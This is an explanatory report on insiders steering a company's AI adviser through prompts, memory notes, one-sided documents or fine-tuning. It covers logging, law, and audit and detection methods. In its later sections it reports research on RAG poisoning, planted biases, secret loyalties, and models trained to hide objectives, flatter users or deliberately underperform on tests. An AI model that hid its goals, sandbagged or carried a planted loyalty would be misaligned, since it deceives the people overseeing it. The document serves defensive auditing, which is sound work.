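Storing the records is cheap. If each one contains about 3,000 words, or 20 kilobytes, a thousand questions every working day produce about 5 gigabytes a year. Confidentiality is a bigger problem. A complete log contains employees' half-formed questions about redundancies and illness, and opponents in a lawsuit can demand to see it, so company lawyers may want to delete it early.

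*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a system log of inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation and weak oversight. At the pump manufacturer, for example, the log might record a balanced answer but not the fact that no committee member opened it.

Logs also lose their value when nobody reads them. Reading everything is unrealistic, but an auditor could reconstruct the advice behind the five largest contracts each quarter. That would also show whether the adviser versions recorded in the log still exist, before investigators need them.

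### The highest score an employee can get

Since people can't review every change, some designs let software decide which ones need a person. Roy and Basu (2026), in *MemSentry*, describe a system that screens each note before an AI agent saves it to memory. MemSentry accepts the note, holds it for human review or quarantines it. It first gives the source a trust score, T, which is 0 for an unverified outsider and 1 for an employee who has logged in properly. Verified outsiders and unverified internal sources get 0.5. It then estimates how much the note would weaken the company's security:

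harm = semantic risk × duration × (1 − T) × reach × access factor

Semantic risk measures how dangerous the text looks. Reach is the share of the company's systems that the note could affect, and the access factor rises from 1 to 2 if the person is not authorized for those systems. For a verified employee, 1 − T is zero, so the estimated harm is zero whatever the note contains.

The overall risk score has five parts:

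risk = 0.25 × (1 − T) + 0.30 × semantic risk + 0.20 × access risk + 0.15 × scaled harm + 0.10 × reach

MemSentry quarantines a note that scores 0.70 or more. For a verified employee, the first and fourth of the score's five parts are zero, and the other three can't add up to more than 0.60. MemSentry therefore wouldn't quarantine the employee's note even if it were extremely dangerous and concerned systems they had no right to use.

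Roy and Basu tested MemSentry on 1,000 scenarios written by GPT-4. It caught every attack from outside, but only because one of its rules quarantines everything from unverified outsiders. When they ran all the scenarios as though a single verified insider had written them, MemSentry quarantined none.

They say this is deliberate because they want a person to review an employee's suspicious notes before anything blocks them. This is defensible because most odd notes from employees are innocent, and blocking them would interrupt work. But the reviewer sees only the notes that MemSentry flags. When the insider had full authorization, the best of four text classifiers sent 91% of the security-sensitive notes to review, while the worst sent less than 3% and let the rest into memory. The 91% is probably too high, because the test included the 700 scenarios Roy and Basu had used to train the classifier.

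The scenarios concern security; one example is a request to ignore alerts from a server. A note from the procurement manager about avoiding production stoppages would probably count as an ordinary preference, with a semantic risk of 0.05. If she is authorized to save it, its total score would be about 0.02, and MemSentry would accept it without requiring anyone's approval.

Any system that scores risk by who is asking will underrate steering, because steering comes from people with legitimate access. A formula that multiplies harm by distrust of the source, for example, gives steering the lowest scores. Logging in proves that the manager is who she says she is, but not that she has no stake in the castings contract. It would be better to set trust by both person and subject. The manager could then change the adviser's date format freely but would need approval to change anything about suppliers.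 The company would have to know who has a stake in what, and people don't always declare family ties, but it could start by treating everyone in procurement as having a stake in supplier questions.

Roy and Basu also tried ten pairs of nearly identical notes, such as a request with the system owner's approval attached and the same request without it. The best classifier handled both notes correctly in only three pairs. A company with proper change records could look up whether the owner had approved.

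### Management override

These controls work only if the person steering the adviser has to get past somebody else. Auditors call it "management override" when a manager can set the controls aside, often because she is in charge of them. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might expose them.

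US auditing standards require auditors to consider this risk at every company, however honest its managers seem. Auditors must test accounting entries, look for bias in management's past estimates and ask whether large, unusual transactions had a business purpose. A similar review would work for an AI adviser. Once a quarter, a person outside management could list every change that an executive requested or hurried through and check which decisions followed.

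Some rules can bind executives directly. The company can deny them editing rights to the prompt, the corpus and the logs, and automatically notify the board's audit committee whenever someone uses the emergency route. It can also record both who asked for a change and who typed it. This takes almost no effort and would have helped at the World Bank, where the dispute was over who had requested which changes. But if an executive makes a request in person, the record depends on the administrator's willingness to name their boss.

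Companies listed in the United States must have an audit committee of independent directors. The committee could control access to the adviser's logs and appoint the person who reviews them, so that the reviewer's pay doesn't depend on the executives under review. But the committee meets only a few times a year and gets most of its information from management. Enron had an audit committee chaired by a former accounting professor, yet Banerjee and Aarne cite the company as an example of concentrated power without accountability.

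The same committees must provide a confidential channel for employees' complaints about accounting and auditing. A complaint that a director had a line about punctuality added to a chatbot's settings isn't obviously about accounting or auditing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, wire fraud or certain related offences. An administrator who thinks an edit was improper but doesn't know whether it was fraud is less protected. The company can partly fix this by naming AI advisers in its own whistleblowing policy and promising the same protection.

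Executives may also be able to delete the evidence, as Krafton's chief executive did with his ChatGPT logs. Keeping a copy of the adviser's logs with an outside firm is the most complete remedy, but it means sharing confidential questions. A cheaper method is to send the outside firm a hash each day:

today's hash = hash of (yesterday's hash + today's log)

Each hash depends on all the earlier ones, so altering an entry from March changes every hash from then on, and these no longer match the outside firm's copies of the hashes. The firm never sees the log. This method reveals tampering but can't restore what someone deleted, and it doesn't cover conversations that were never logged, such as those on an executive's personal account.

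### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but they apply to few company advisers, and the important ones have not yet taken effect. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include those used in any of eight sensitive areas. Employment is one of these areas, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The rules would therefore cover an adviser that ranks job applicants, but normally not the castings adviser, because choosing a supplier is not one of the eight areas. A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, and the European Commission gives the example of a hiring tool that recruiters can override. According to *Employment Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's reading of the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement matters only as evidence that the system does narrow procedural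 or preparatory work, or improves something a person has already done.

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight areas and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety laws. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether a new system prompt would count as such a change. If it doesn't, a company could keep an old hiring adviser outside the rules for years while rewriting its instructions.

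Once the duties apply, a high-risk system must record events automatically. *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications, but it doesn't expressly require them to record the version of each prompt or document. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, companies that use such a system must keep the logs they control for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the system. The alterations at Two Sigma went on for 21 months, so a firm that kept logs for only six months would have lost the first 15 months of evidence by the time they ended.

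Article 26 also requires a company that controls the input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. This may be the Act's most useful rule against steering. The Act defines input data broadly enough to include retrieved documents, so a company whose hiring adviser uses a one-sided corpus could break the rule even if every document in the corpus is true.

The security rules fit insider steering less well. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs. An authorized employee is arguably neither unauthorized nor a third party. The article also requires measures against data poisoning, where appropriate, without specifying who the attacker is, which supports a broader reading that includes insiders. But it defines data poisoning as manipulation of the training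 data, so the manager's ten true passages in the corpus would probably not count.

American bank regulators have moved the other way. Their April 2026 guidance replaced rules of thumb that banks had followed since 2011, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Even for the models it covers, the Federal Reserve says banks will not face criticism merely for departing from it, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another bank regulator, promised a request for information on AI "in the near future". The agencies don't seem to have issued it yet, and The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* notes that such a request imposes no new rules. For now, a bank that uses a language model to advise on loans has to decide for itself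 how much of the guidance to follow.

Other listed companies in the United States must maintain internal accounting controls, and their managers must assess their controls over financial reporting every year. These duties would cover an adviser that helps estimate the value of a plant in the accounts, but probably not one that recommends a foundry, because the accounts can correctly record a badly chosen contract. In 2024 a federal judge in New York rejected the SEC's attempt to treat the cybersecurity of SolarWinds, a software company, as an accounting control, which suggests courts will read the term narrowly.

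California and New York have laws on the internal use of the most advanced models, but these laws apply to the companies that develop the models. Delaney and colleagues point out that both laws require developers to describe and follow a plan for managing the risks but set no minimum standard for the plan.

The most practical text is Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. It includes change control, approval by two people and separation of duties, and it recommends that people who administer access should not also administer the audit logs. The catalogue is mandatory for federal agencies and voluntary for other organizations. NIST's 2023 AI risk framework and 2024 generative AI profile are also voluntary. A company could adopt all three and still let procurement approve the supplier weights if nobody noticed the conflict of interest.

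### Directors who relied on the adviser

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(e) of the corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The section also covers advice from any other "person" if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's expert competence and the company selected the person with reasonable care.

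An AI adviser probably isn't a "person" in this sense, but no Delaware court seems to have decided the question. The Krafton case didn't settle it because that case turned on a contract. A director who asks a chatbot directly therefore can't count on the protection. But if an employee writes a memo with the adviser's help and signs it, the memo is an employee's report, and directors who read it in good faith are probably protected. This gives directors an incentive to rely on a manager's summary, which may be legally safer than the adviser's full answer, even though the summary gives the manager another chance to steer.

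In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court refused this protection to directors who had approved the sale of their company after a 20-minute presentation, and distinguished good-faith reliance from blind reliance. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the court listed ways to defeat the defence, including proof that the directors didn't rely on the expert or were at fault for a careless selection. A board that never asked who maintains the adviser might find it hard to answer a claim of careless selection. Still, directors who were merely careless rarely pay damages, because most large Delaware companies have adopted a clause that shields them. Directors who knowingly ignored warnings about the adviser are at greater risk, because courts can treat that as bad faith.

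Section 141(e) protects only directors, so a chief executive who relies on the adviser while running the company has to defend the decision on other grounds.

### When steering is illegal

If North pays the manager to tilt the adviser, she is taking a kickback, and the use of AI makes little legal difference. The law is less clear if she only has a relative at North. Employees owe their employer loyalty, and hiding a personal interest while influencing a contract would normally breach that duty. Delaware's Supreme Court was fairly strict with senior officers in *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020). It allowed shareholders to sue a chief executive who had negotiated a merger without telling his board about a proposal that could greatly increase his pay. The court treated a fact as material if it would have been important to the directors' decision. By that standard, an officer who secretly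 rewrote the board's adviser would struggle to argue that the change was immaterial.

Criminal fraud is harder to prove. Federal wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property through a material deception. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited the separate offence of depriving an employer of "honest services" to bribes and kickbacks, so hiding a family interest isn't enough for that offence.

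*Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) is even closer to the supplier case. Insiders helped write the selection criteria for a state-funded development programme to favour one builder, who then won a $750 million project. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because prosecutors had argued only that he deprived the programme of valuable information for its decision, and such information isn't property. Steering deprives the committee of much the same thing. But in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the court held that winning a contract through material lies can be fraud even if the customer suffers no financial loss. Prosecutors would therefore have to show that the manager helped North get the company's money by deception. If all her documents are true, the deception would have to be that she presented the advice as neutral, and it is uncertain whether a court would accept that.

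English law may reach further. Under the Fraud Act 2006, someone whose position requires them to protect another's financial interests commits fraud if they dishonestly abuse that position, intending to make a gain or cause a loss, even if they make no false statement.

Computer-crime law is uncertain as well. Banerjee and Aarne believe nobody has tested the main US statute on authorized employees who subvert a model. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person doesn't exceed authorized access by using permitted data for a bad purpose, which would help the manager. But in 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT worker who had deleted his employer's files, because permission to use a system isn't permission to damage it. A court would have to decide whether adding ten true passages about North counts as damage.

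If the manager sincerely prefers North and gains nothing, she may have broken no law, and her employer may have only a disciplinary case. The company could make such cases clearer in advance by requiring everyone who changes the adviser to declare on a form any stake in its answers. If a manager with a relative at North wrote "none", her employer could prove she lied without having to explain system prompts in court.

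## Testing the adviser for slant

A declaration form works only if people fill it in honestly, and an approver stops only the changes that look wrong. If the procurement manager's changes got past both, the company can still test the adviser. Suppose the committee has a memo recommending North, and an internal auditor wants to know why the adviser favors North. He uses the version log to rebuild the adviser as it was on the day it answered, and he tests that copy so that nobody can alter what he is testing.

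### Swapping the names

A paired test asks the adviser the same question twice with one detail changed. The tester writes records for two suppliers with identical prices, deliveries and inspections, and calls one North and the other South. One version lists North first and the other lists South first, so any habit of favouring the first supplier cancels out. Across both versions, an adviser unaffected by the names should pick each supplier about half the time. If it picks North 60% of the time, the name is affecting the answer. The cause could be a line in the system prompt that mentions North, or fine-tuning that taught the model to favour North.

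This test can't detect a slanted corpus, because the auditor's own records replace the real files and the manager's ten passages never reach the model. Swapping the names throughout the real corpus, so that every document about North becomes one about South, wouldn't detect the slant either. The ten passages would then praise South and the adviser would recommend South, as would a fair adviser that follows its evidence.

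Name swaps also miss a hidden emphasis on punctuality. Two identical suppliers are equally punctual, and in the swapped corpus the punctual supplier still wins under its new name. To find the emphasis, the auditor has to vary the price. In the earlier scoring example, South had 8 for price and 6 for punctuality, and North had 9 for punctuality. He can make North gradually more expensive until the adviser recommends each supplier equally often. If that happens when North's price score is p, the weight on price is:

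w = 3 / (11 − p)

At the agreed weight of 65%, the tie should come at a price score of about 6.4. If it comes at about 5.5, the adviser is behaving as though price counted for only 55%. In practice the tie will be blurred, so the estimate will be rough.

The answer can also depend on who is asking. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, using scripted users who differed only in the political identity they revealed. On abortion, GPT took a position and matched it to each user's views. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and with almost nobody else. Averaging over all users would have hidden GPT's pattern, and discarding refusals would have hidden Claude's. Timoneda also asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and every system went along with the user, so their restraint on politics was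 not due to an inability to take sides.

The auditor can borrow most of this design. He should ask both as a member of finance and as a member of procurement, and count "no clear difference" as a separate outcome. He should also include a purchase in which nobody has a stake, such as printer paper. If the adviser favours the punctual supplier there too, the cause is probably a general emphasis on punctuality.

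### How many answers are enough

Because the adviser's answers vary, a few extra recommendations of North could be luck. Let p₁ be the share of answers favouring North in one condition and p₂ the share in the other. The number of answers the auditor needs in each condition is roughly:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the conditions don't differ. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₂ is 0.84. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%:

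n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10² ≈ 385

| Rise in recommendations of North | Answers needed per condition |
| --- | --- |
| 50% to 70% | 91 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,804 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. The name swap takes fewer answers because the auditor already knows that an adviser without a preference would pick North half the time. He needs about 194 answers in total to tell 60% from 50%.

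The formula assumes independent answers, so asking one question 385 times won't work if the software always chooses the most likely words. Varying the wording helps, but answers to the same wording still resemble each other. Suppose the auditor writes 77 wordings and asks each five times, and the correlation between answers to the same wording is 0.5. The 385 answers then provide about as much information as 385 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 128, independent ones. Using more wordings and repeating each one less would provide more information from the same number of answers.

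The auditor should also decide what to test before he looks at any answers, as Timoneda did by registering the experiment in advance. If he tests 20 pairs of suppliers at the 5% significance level, he should expect one false alarm on average even if the adviser has no slant.

### Comparing with a reference adviser

A reference adviser is a separately held copy of the adviser with known documents, instructions and weights. The auditor asks it the committee's question in many wordings and compares its answers with the working adviser's. If the reference adviser recommends North 30% of the time and the working adviser does so 50% of the time, some difference between them is affecting the recommendation.

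To find out which part is responsible, he moves one part at a time from the working adviser to the reference. Adding the working system prompt might raise the reference's figure from 30% to 40%, and adding the working corpus instead might raise it to 36%. The combined effect may not be the sum of the two, since a prompt that stresses punctuality makes every passage about deliveries count for more. Testing all combinations of prompt, memory, corpus and weights takes 16 versions. At 385 answers each, that makes 6,160 answers, which a computer can process easily but a person would need a long time to read.

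A company without a reference adviser can still rerun the question without the system prompt. But this also removes legitimate instructions, such as a policy of excluding suppliers without audited accounts, so a different answer is only weak evidence of slant. Rerunning the question with the last approved version of the prompt is a better test. If there isn't one, the auditor can remove one sentence at a time from the current prompt and see which removals change the recommendation.

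The reference is hard to keep up to date. Without updates, its answers will differ from the working adviser's just because it lacks this year's delivery records. If it copies every new file from the working corpus, it will also receive the manager's ten passages. Whoever holds the reference should collect new documents from their source, for example by getting inspection reports from the quality laboratory rather than from procurement's folder. The company also has to create the reference before anyone slants the adviser, because a copy of a slanted adviser will have the same slant.

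### Removing documents

If the corpus seems to be responsible, the auditor can remove the retrieved passages one at a time and see how the answer changes. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, describe this method, which engineers call leave-one-out. The contribution of a passage is:

P(answer with all passages) − P(answer with all passages except this one)

Leave-one-out fails when several passages support the same answer. Suppose three of the five retrieved passages praise North, and the adviser recommends North 90% of the time if it sees at least one of them and 30% of the time if it sees none. Removing one of the three leaves the other two, so the rate stays at 90% and each passage gets a contribution of zero, even though together they raise the rate by 60 percentage points.

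The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this mistake. It averages how much each passage changes the answer when added, across every possible order of adding them. In the example, whichever of the three passages comes first adds 60 points and the other two add nothing. Each comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets 20 points.

The computation required grows quickly with the number of passages, because five passages have 32 possible subsets and ten have 1,024. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) caps trials at ten times the number of documents, or 100 trials for ten documents. Its calculation treats documents as independent, which it notes is unrealistic when they all answer the same question. For long inputs, TracLLM scores groups of passages, discards the groups that matter least and splits the rest until single passages remain. On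 one collection, it found 89% of the texts that a PoisonedRAG attack had planted.

If a company records who wrote each document, the auditor has a simpler option. He can remove everything the procurement manager wrote and see whether the recommendation changes. As a comparison, he should then remove the same number of relevant passages by other people, because losing that many passages may change a close decision no matter who wrote them. He should also rerun the search after each removal, since the passages that replace the removed ones may come from the same report.

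Asking the adviser which documents it relied on is quicker but less trustworthy. Wang and colleagues found that malicious instructions in a document can make a model cite the wrong sources.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Security researchers have automated much of this work, usually for cases where somebody planted a falsehood. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first such system, RAGForensics. It starts from a question and a wrong answer reported by a user. A language model judges whether each of the five retrieved passages pushes towards that answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct. RAGForensics removes the passages that do and keeps searching until it has five that don't. In tests of three attacks on three collections, it classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of passages correctly.

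RAGForensics would work badly on the supplier question. If the auditor reported "North" as the wrong answer, it would remove every passage that supports North, including the honest ones, and the adviser would then switch to South. RAGForensics treats an error that survives the removal as not caused by poisoning, so it would take the switch as a sign of poisoning, even if the recommendation of North was fair.

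In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) score passages on three signals: how close their vectors are to the question's in the search software, how well their meaning matches the question, and how much they push the model towards the reported answer. A clustering program then separates the suspicious passages from the rest. This depends on honest passages giving little support to the wrong answer, which is a reasonable assumption for a false claim such as "Tim Cook runs OpenAI", but honest files contain plenty of support for North.

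*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) traces an answer to particular words within a passage by hiding pieces of text and replaying the original run. This could help find one misleading sentence that someone had added to a long inspection report. It works only if the company logged the exact text the model received, since a later search may return different passages.

TRACE, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, introduced in June 2026, doesn't need anyone to report a wrong answer. Before the adviser answers, TRACE measures how strongly each token (a word or part of a word) in the retrieved passages pushes the model to begin with "Yes, the answer is:". For a token with vector xᵢ, the measure is:

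influence = ‖∇ log P(opening | text)‖

Here, ∇ is how quickly the log-probability of that opening changes as xᵢ changes. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and anything in the question. In its balanced setting, it keeps phrases that recur in at least four of the five passages. It then repeats the calculation with each phrase as the answer and raises an alert if the same influential tokens appear in at least three passages.

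With that setting, TRACE detected 88% of poisoned sets of passages and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones. The calculation takes about a second on some models, but it needs access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model usually doesn't have.

TRACE looks for suspicious agreement among sources, but honest sources often agree too. When Chen and colleagues tested it on 17 questions for which at least three clean passages directly supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. They acknowledge that TRACE can't distinguish honest agreement from planted agreement. In the supplier case, if the committee asks whether North or South is better, TRACE can't identify either as the planted answer because it ignores names that appear in the question.

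### Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base

The weights are harder to inspect than the documents, but the auditor can compare the fine-tuned model with the vendor's original. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) does this with logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token. The method runs both models on ordinary web text, subtracts the original's scores from the fine-tuned model's, and counts which tokens most often show the largest increases. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may raise the score of "cake" even in text about something else. On models with planted biases, the method found tokens related to more than a third of the biases, without anyone asking about them.

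At the pump manufacturer, the list would probably contain "castings" and "delivery", as it should after training on procurement memos. The auditor needs to know whether North gained more than South. He can give both models an even-handed comparison that stops just before the supplier's name, and calculate:

shift = [score(North) − score(South)] in the fine-tuned model − [score(North) − score(South)] in the original

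A shift of 2 means that fine-tuning multiplied North's odds against South by e², or about 7.4, as the manager's 100 ratings did in the earlier example. The original model may have its own slant, which this calculation would not measure.

If the vendor doesn't reveal scores, the auditor can ask both models the same questions and have a language model describe how their answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that a method of this kind did about as well as one that examines a model's internal features. They recommend such comparisons because ordinary tests detect only the problems the test designers thought of.

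The table's entries apply when the auditor has the right reference adviser and enough answers. "Yes" means a test can catch that form of steering, though it may not always do so.

| What the insider did | Name swap | Reference adviser | Removing documents | No system prompt | Comparison with base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named North in the prompt | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
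| Stressed punctuality in the prompt | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Saved a memory note about avoiding stoppages | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Added one-sided documents | No | Yes, if its corpus lacks them | Yes, if the auditor removes them together | No | No |
| Fine-tuned the model to prefer North | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuned the model to prefer punctuality | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
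| Worded the question unfairly, picked one answer from ten or cut the memo | No | No | No | No | No |

The last row needs the log of questions and answers.

### Auditing a model without a suspect

The auditor in these tests already suspects North, but researchers have also tried to find hidden behaviour without knowing what to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind exercise in which four teams of people investigated a model whose trainers had given it a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how training rewarded its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. Kocher and colleagues describe a harder exercise with five models, two of which were deliberately underperforming on certain tests. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

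People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid confessing it. After questioning a model, the agent made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. This rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had a second model write many text openings for the tested model to continue.

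The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it ranged from 51% for the easiest training method to 22% for the hardest. The agent reliably noticed flattery, which turns up in ordinary conversation. With chat alone, it rarely identified a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An adviser that favours North only when someone compares castings suppliers would be similarly easy to miss. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one.

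*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, October 2025) measured false alarms. It tested an AI agent that could read the training file, question the original and fine-tuned models, and rate the risk of the fine-tuning from 0 to 10. Eight of the fine-tuned models had undergone attacks meant to make them help with harmful requests, and five had received harmless training. With all its tools and false alarms limited to 1%, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks. It detected 23.1% with the training file alone and 1.4% by only questioning the models.

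The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, and the agent audited only five harmless models, 20 times each. Combining audits looks promising. When Egler and colleagues gave the reports of ten audits to another agent, which could investigate further, it detected 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms. A single agent with the same access to the data and the models detected 5.6%.

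*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that outside questioning rarely exposed a narrow secret loyalty unless the auditors knew whom the model favoured. If the pump manufacturer's auditor can get the training file, he should therefore read the examples about suppliers before interviewing the model.

### When most flags are wrong

A company might want software that checks every answer its adviser gives and flags the slanted ones. Even a good detector would mostly raise false alarms if slanted answers are rare. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, set out the problem with Bayes' rule. If π is the share of answers that are slanted, the share of flags that are right is:

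precision = (detection rate × π) / [detection rate × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π)]

Suppose 1% of answers are slanted, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 90 of the 100 slanted ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. The people investigating the flags will probably stop taking them seriously within a month.

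Srivastav and colleagues tested how well language models detect manipulation in answers, using ten kinds of manipulation such as promoting a brand or inventing a consensus. When GPT-4.1 was told which kind to look for, it caught 88% of the manipulated answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. When it was told to look for manipulation in general, it caught 80% and wrongly flagged 19%. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers, caught 48% in the general test. The newer GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged fewer clean answers than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulated ones. The manipulation was meant to be obvious, so a slight preference for North would presumably be harder to catch.

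The table applies the formula to the detector in the example and to GPT-4.1's results.

| Share of answers that are slanted | Example detector (90%, 5%) | GPT-4.1, told what to look for (88%, 10%) | GPT-4.1, not told (80%, 19%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 67% | 49% | 32% |
| 20% | 82% | 69% | 51% |

The company could instead audit only its largest contracts, its senior appointments and decisions in which somebody has a known interest, such as a contract for a supplier that employs a manager's relative. It could also audit decisions where somebody edited the prompt shortly before the committee met. Slanted advice should be more common among these cases, and the auditor also knows whom it would favour. If those two advantages moved the company from 1% in the last column to 20% in the middle one, the share of correct flags would rise from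 4% to 69%. Nobody has measured how common steering is in either group, so the 20% is only an illustration.

A second test can also help if it makes different mistakes. If the auditor uses another test with the same error rates to check each answer the example detector flags, 77% of the answers flagged by both will be slanted, even if only 1% of all answers are slanted. However, the two tests together catch only 81% of slanted answers. If both tests wrongly flag the same honest but enthusiastic answers, the second adds very little.

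Insiders can learn which decisions the auditor targets. If he checks every contract above $1 million, the manager can split the castings order into two smaller ones. Some interests also don't appear on any form. The auditor should therefore add a small random sample of other decisions, even though most flags from it will be wrong.

### Slant or a justified preference

North may simply be the better supplier. Srivastav and colleagues knew which answers in their experiments were manipulated because they had produced them. A company doesn't have that knowledge, and the researchers consider it an open research question how to decide what a clean answer should look like.

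The auditor can narrow the question by checking what the committee agreed before it saw the advice. If the committee set the weight on price at 65%, the earlier scores favour South, and an adviser that recommends North from those scores has departed from the committee's criteria. If the committee never agreed on any weights, 55% is about as defensible as 65%, and the tests can show only that someone's choice of weight determined the recommendation.

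He can also give North a worse delivery record in the test files, which should weaken a preference based on punctuality but not a loyalty to North itself. This test won't expose a slanted corpus, because an adviser with one-sided files still responds to what is in them.

A name swap can also pick up a preference that has a reason behind it. If South once had a well-publicized safety recall, for example, the model may have learned about it in training. Adding an invented third name can help. If North and the invented supplier do equally well and both beat South, the model is rating South lower rather than favoring North, and the auditor can look for the reason.

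The manager's better defence of her ten passages is that the old corpus neglected punctuality and she corrected it. If she is right, the reference adviser is the slanted one. The warehouse's own delivery record might settle this, though counting passages can't. Suppose North made 40 deliveries, 12 of them late, and each of the manager's ten passages describes a different punctual delivery. Ten deliveries chosen at random would all be punctual only about 1.5% of the time, so she almost certainly didn't choose at random. If only four of the 40 had been late, a random ten would all be punctual 30% of the time, and her choice would prove very little. Even if she did select punctual deliveries, she may have had an innocent reason, for instance if someone had asked her for examples of good service.

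### Who checks the auditor's tools

An audit can have the same slant it is looking for. If the auditor takes his test files from procurement, he repeats the mistake of Infinity Q's auditor, who valued contracts correctly but from forged terms. If he uses the company's fine-tuned model to judge whether an answer favours North, that model may have learned the same preference as the adviser. Timoneda used two AI judges from different developers and checked them against human coders, which is a sensible minimum.

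The people who maintain the adviser should not see the test questions, because an insider could then make the adviser behave well on just those questions. Egler and colleagues also warn that someone could write training data to distract or mislead an auditing agent, though their own attempts to distract their agent failed.

The most direct way to check the tools is to test the auditor on problems with known answers. Someone else in the company makes 20 copies of the adviser with a slant and 60 without one, mixes them up, and records which are which. If the auditor finds 18 of the 20, his measured detection rate is 90%, but with so few copies the true rate could plausibly be between 70% and 97%. If he raises no false alarms on the 60 clean copies, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%, enough to make most flags wrong when steering is rare. Some of the planted slants should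 come from documents that are true but one-sided, because an auditor who practises only on crude falsehoods will overrate his tools.

A second auditor could then repeat part of the real audit from the logged inputs, using software she chose. If the two auditors disagree about North, they can compare individual answers to find out whether the difference comes from the adviser, the questions or the judge. An executive who wants North to win should not choose either auditor.
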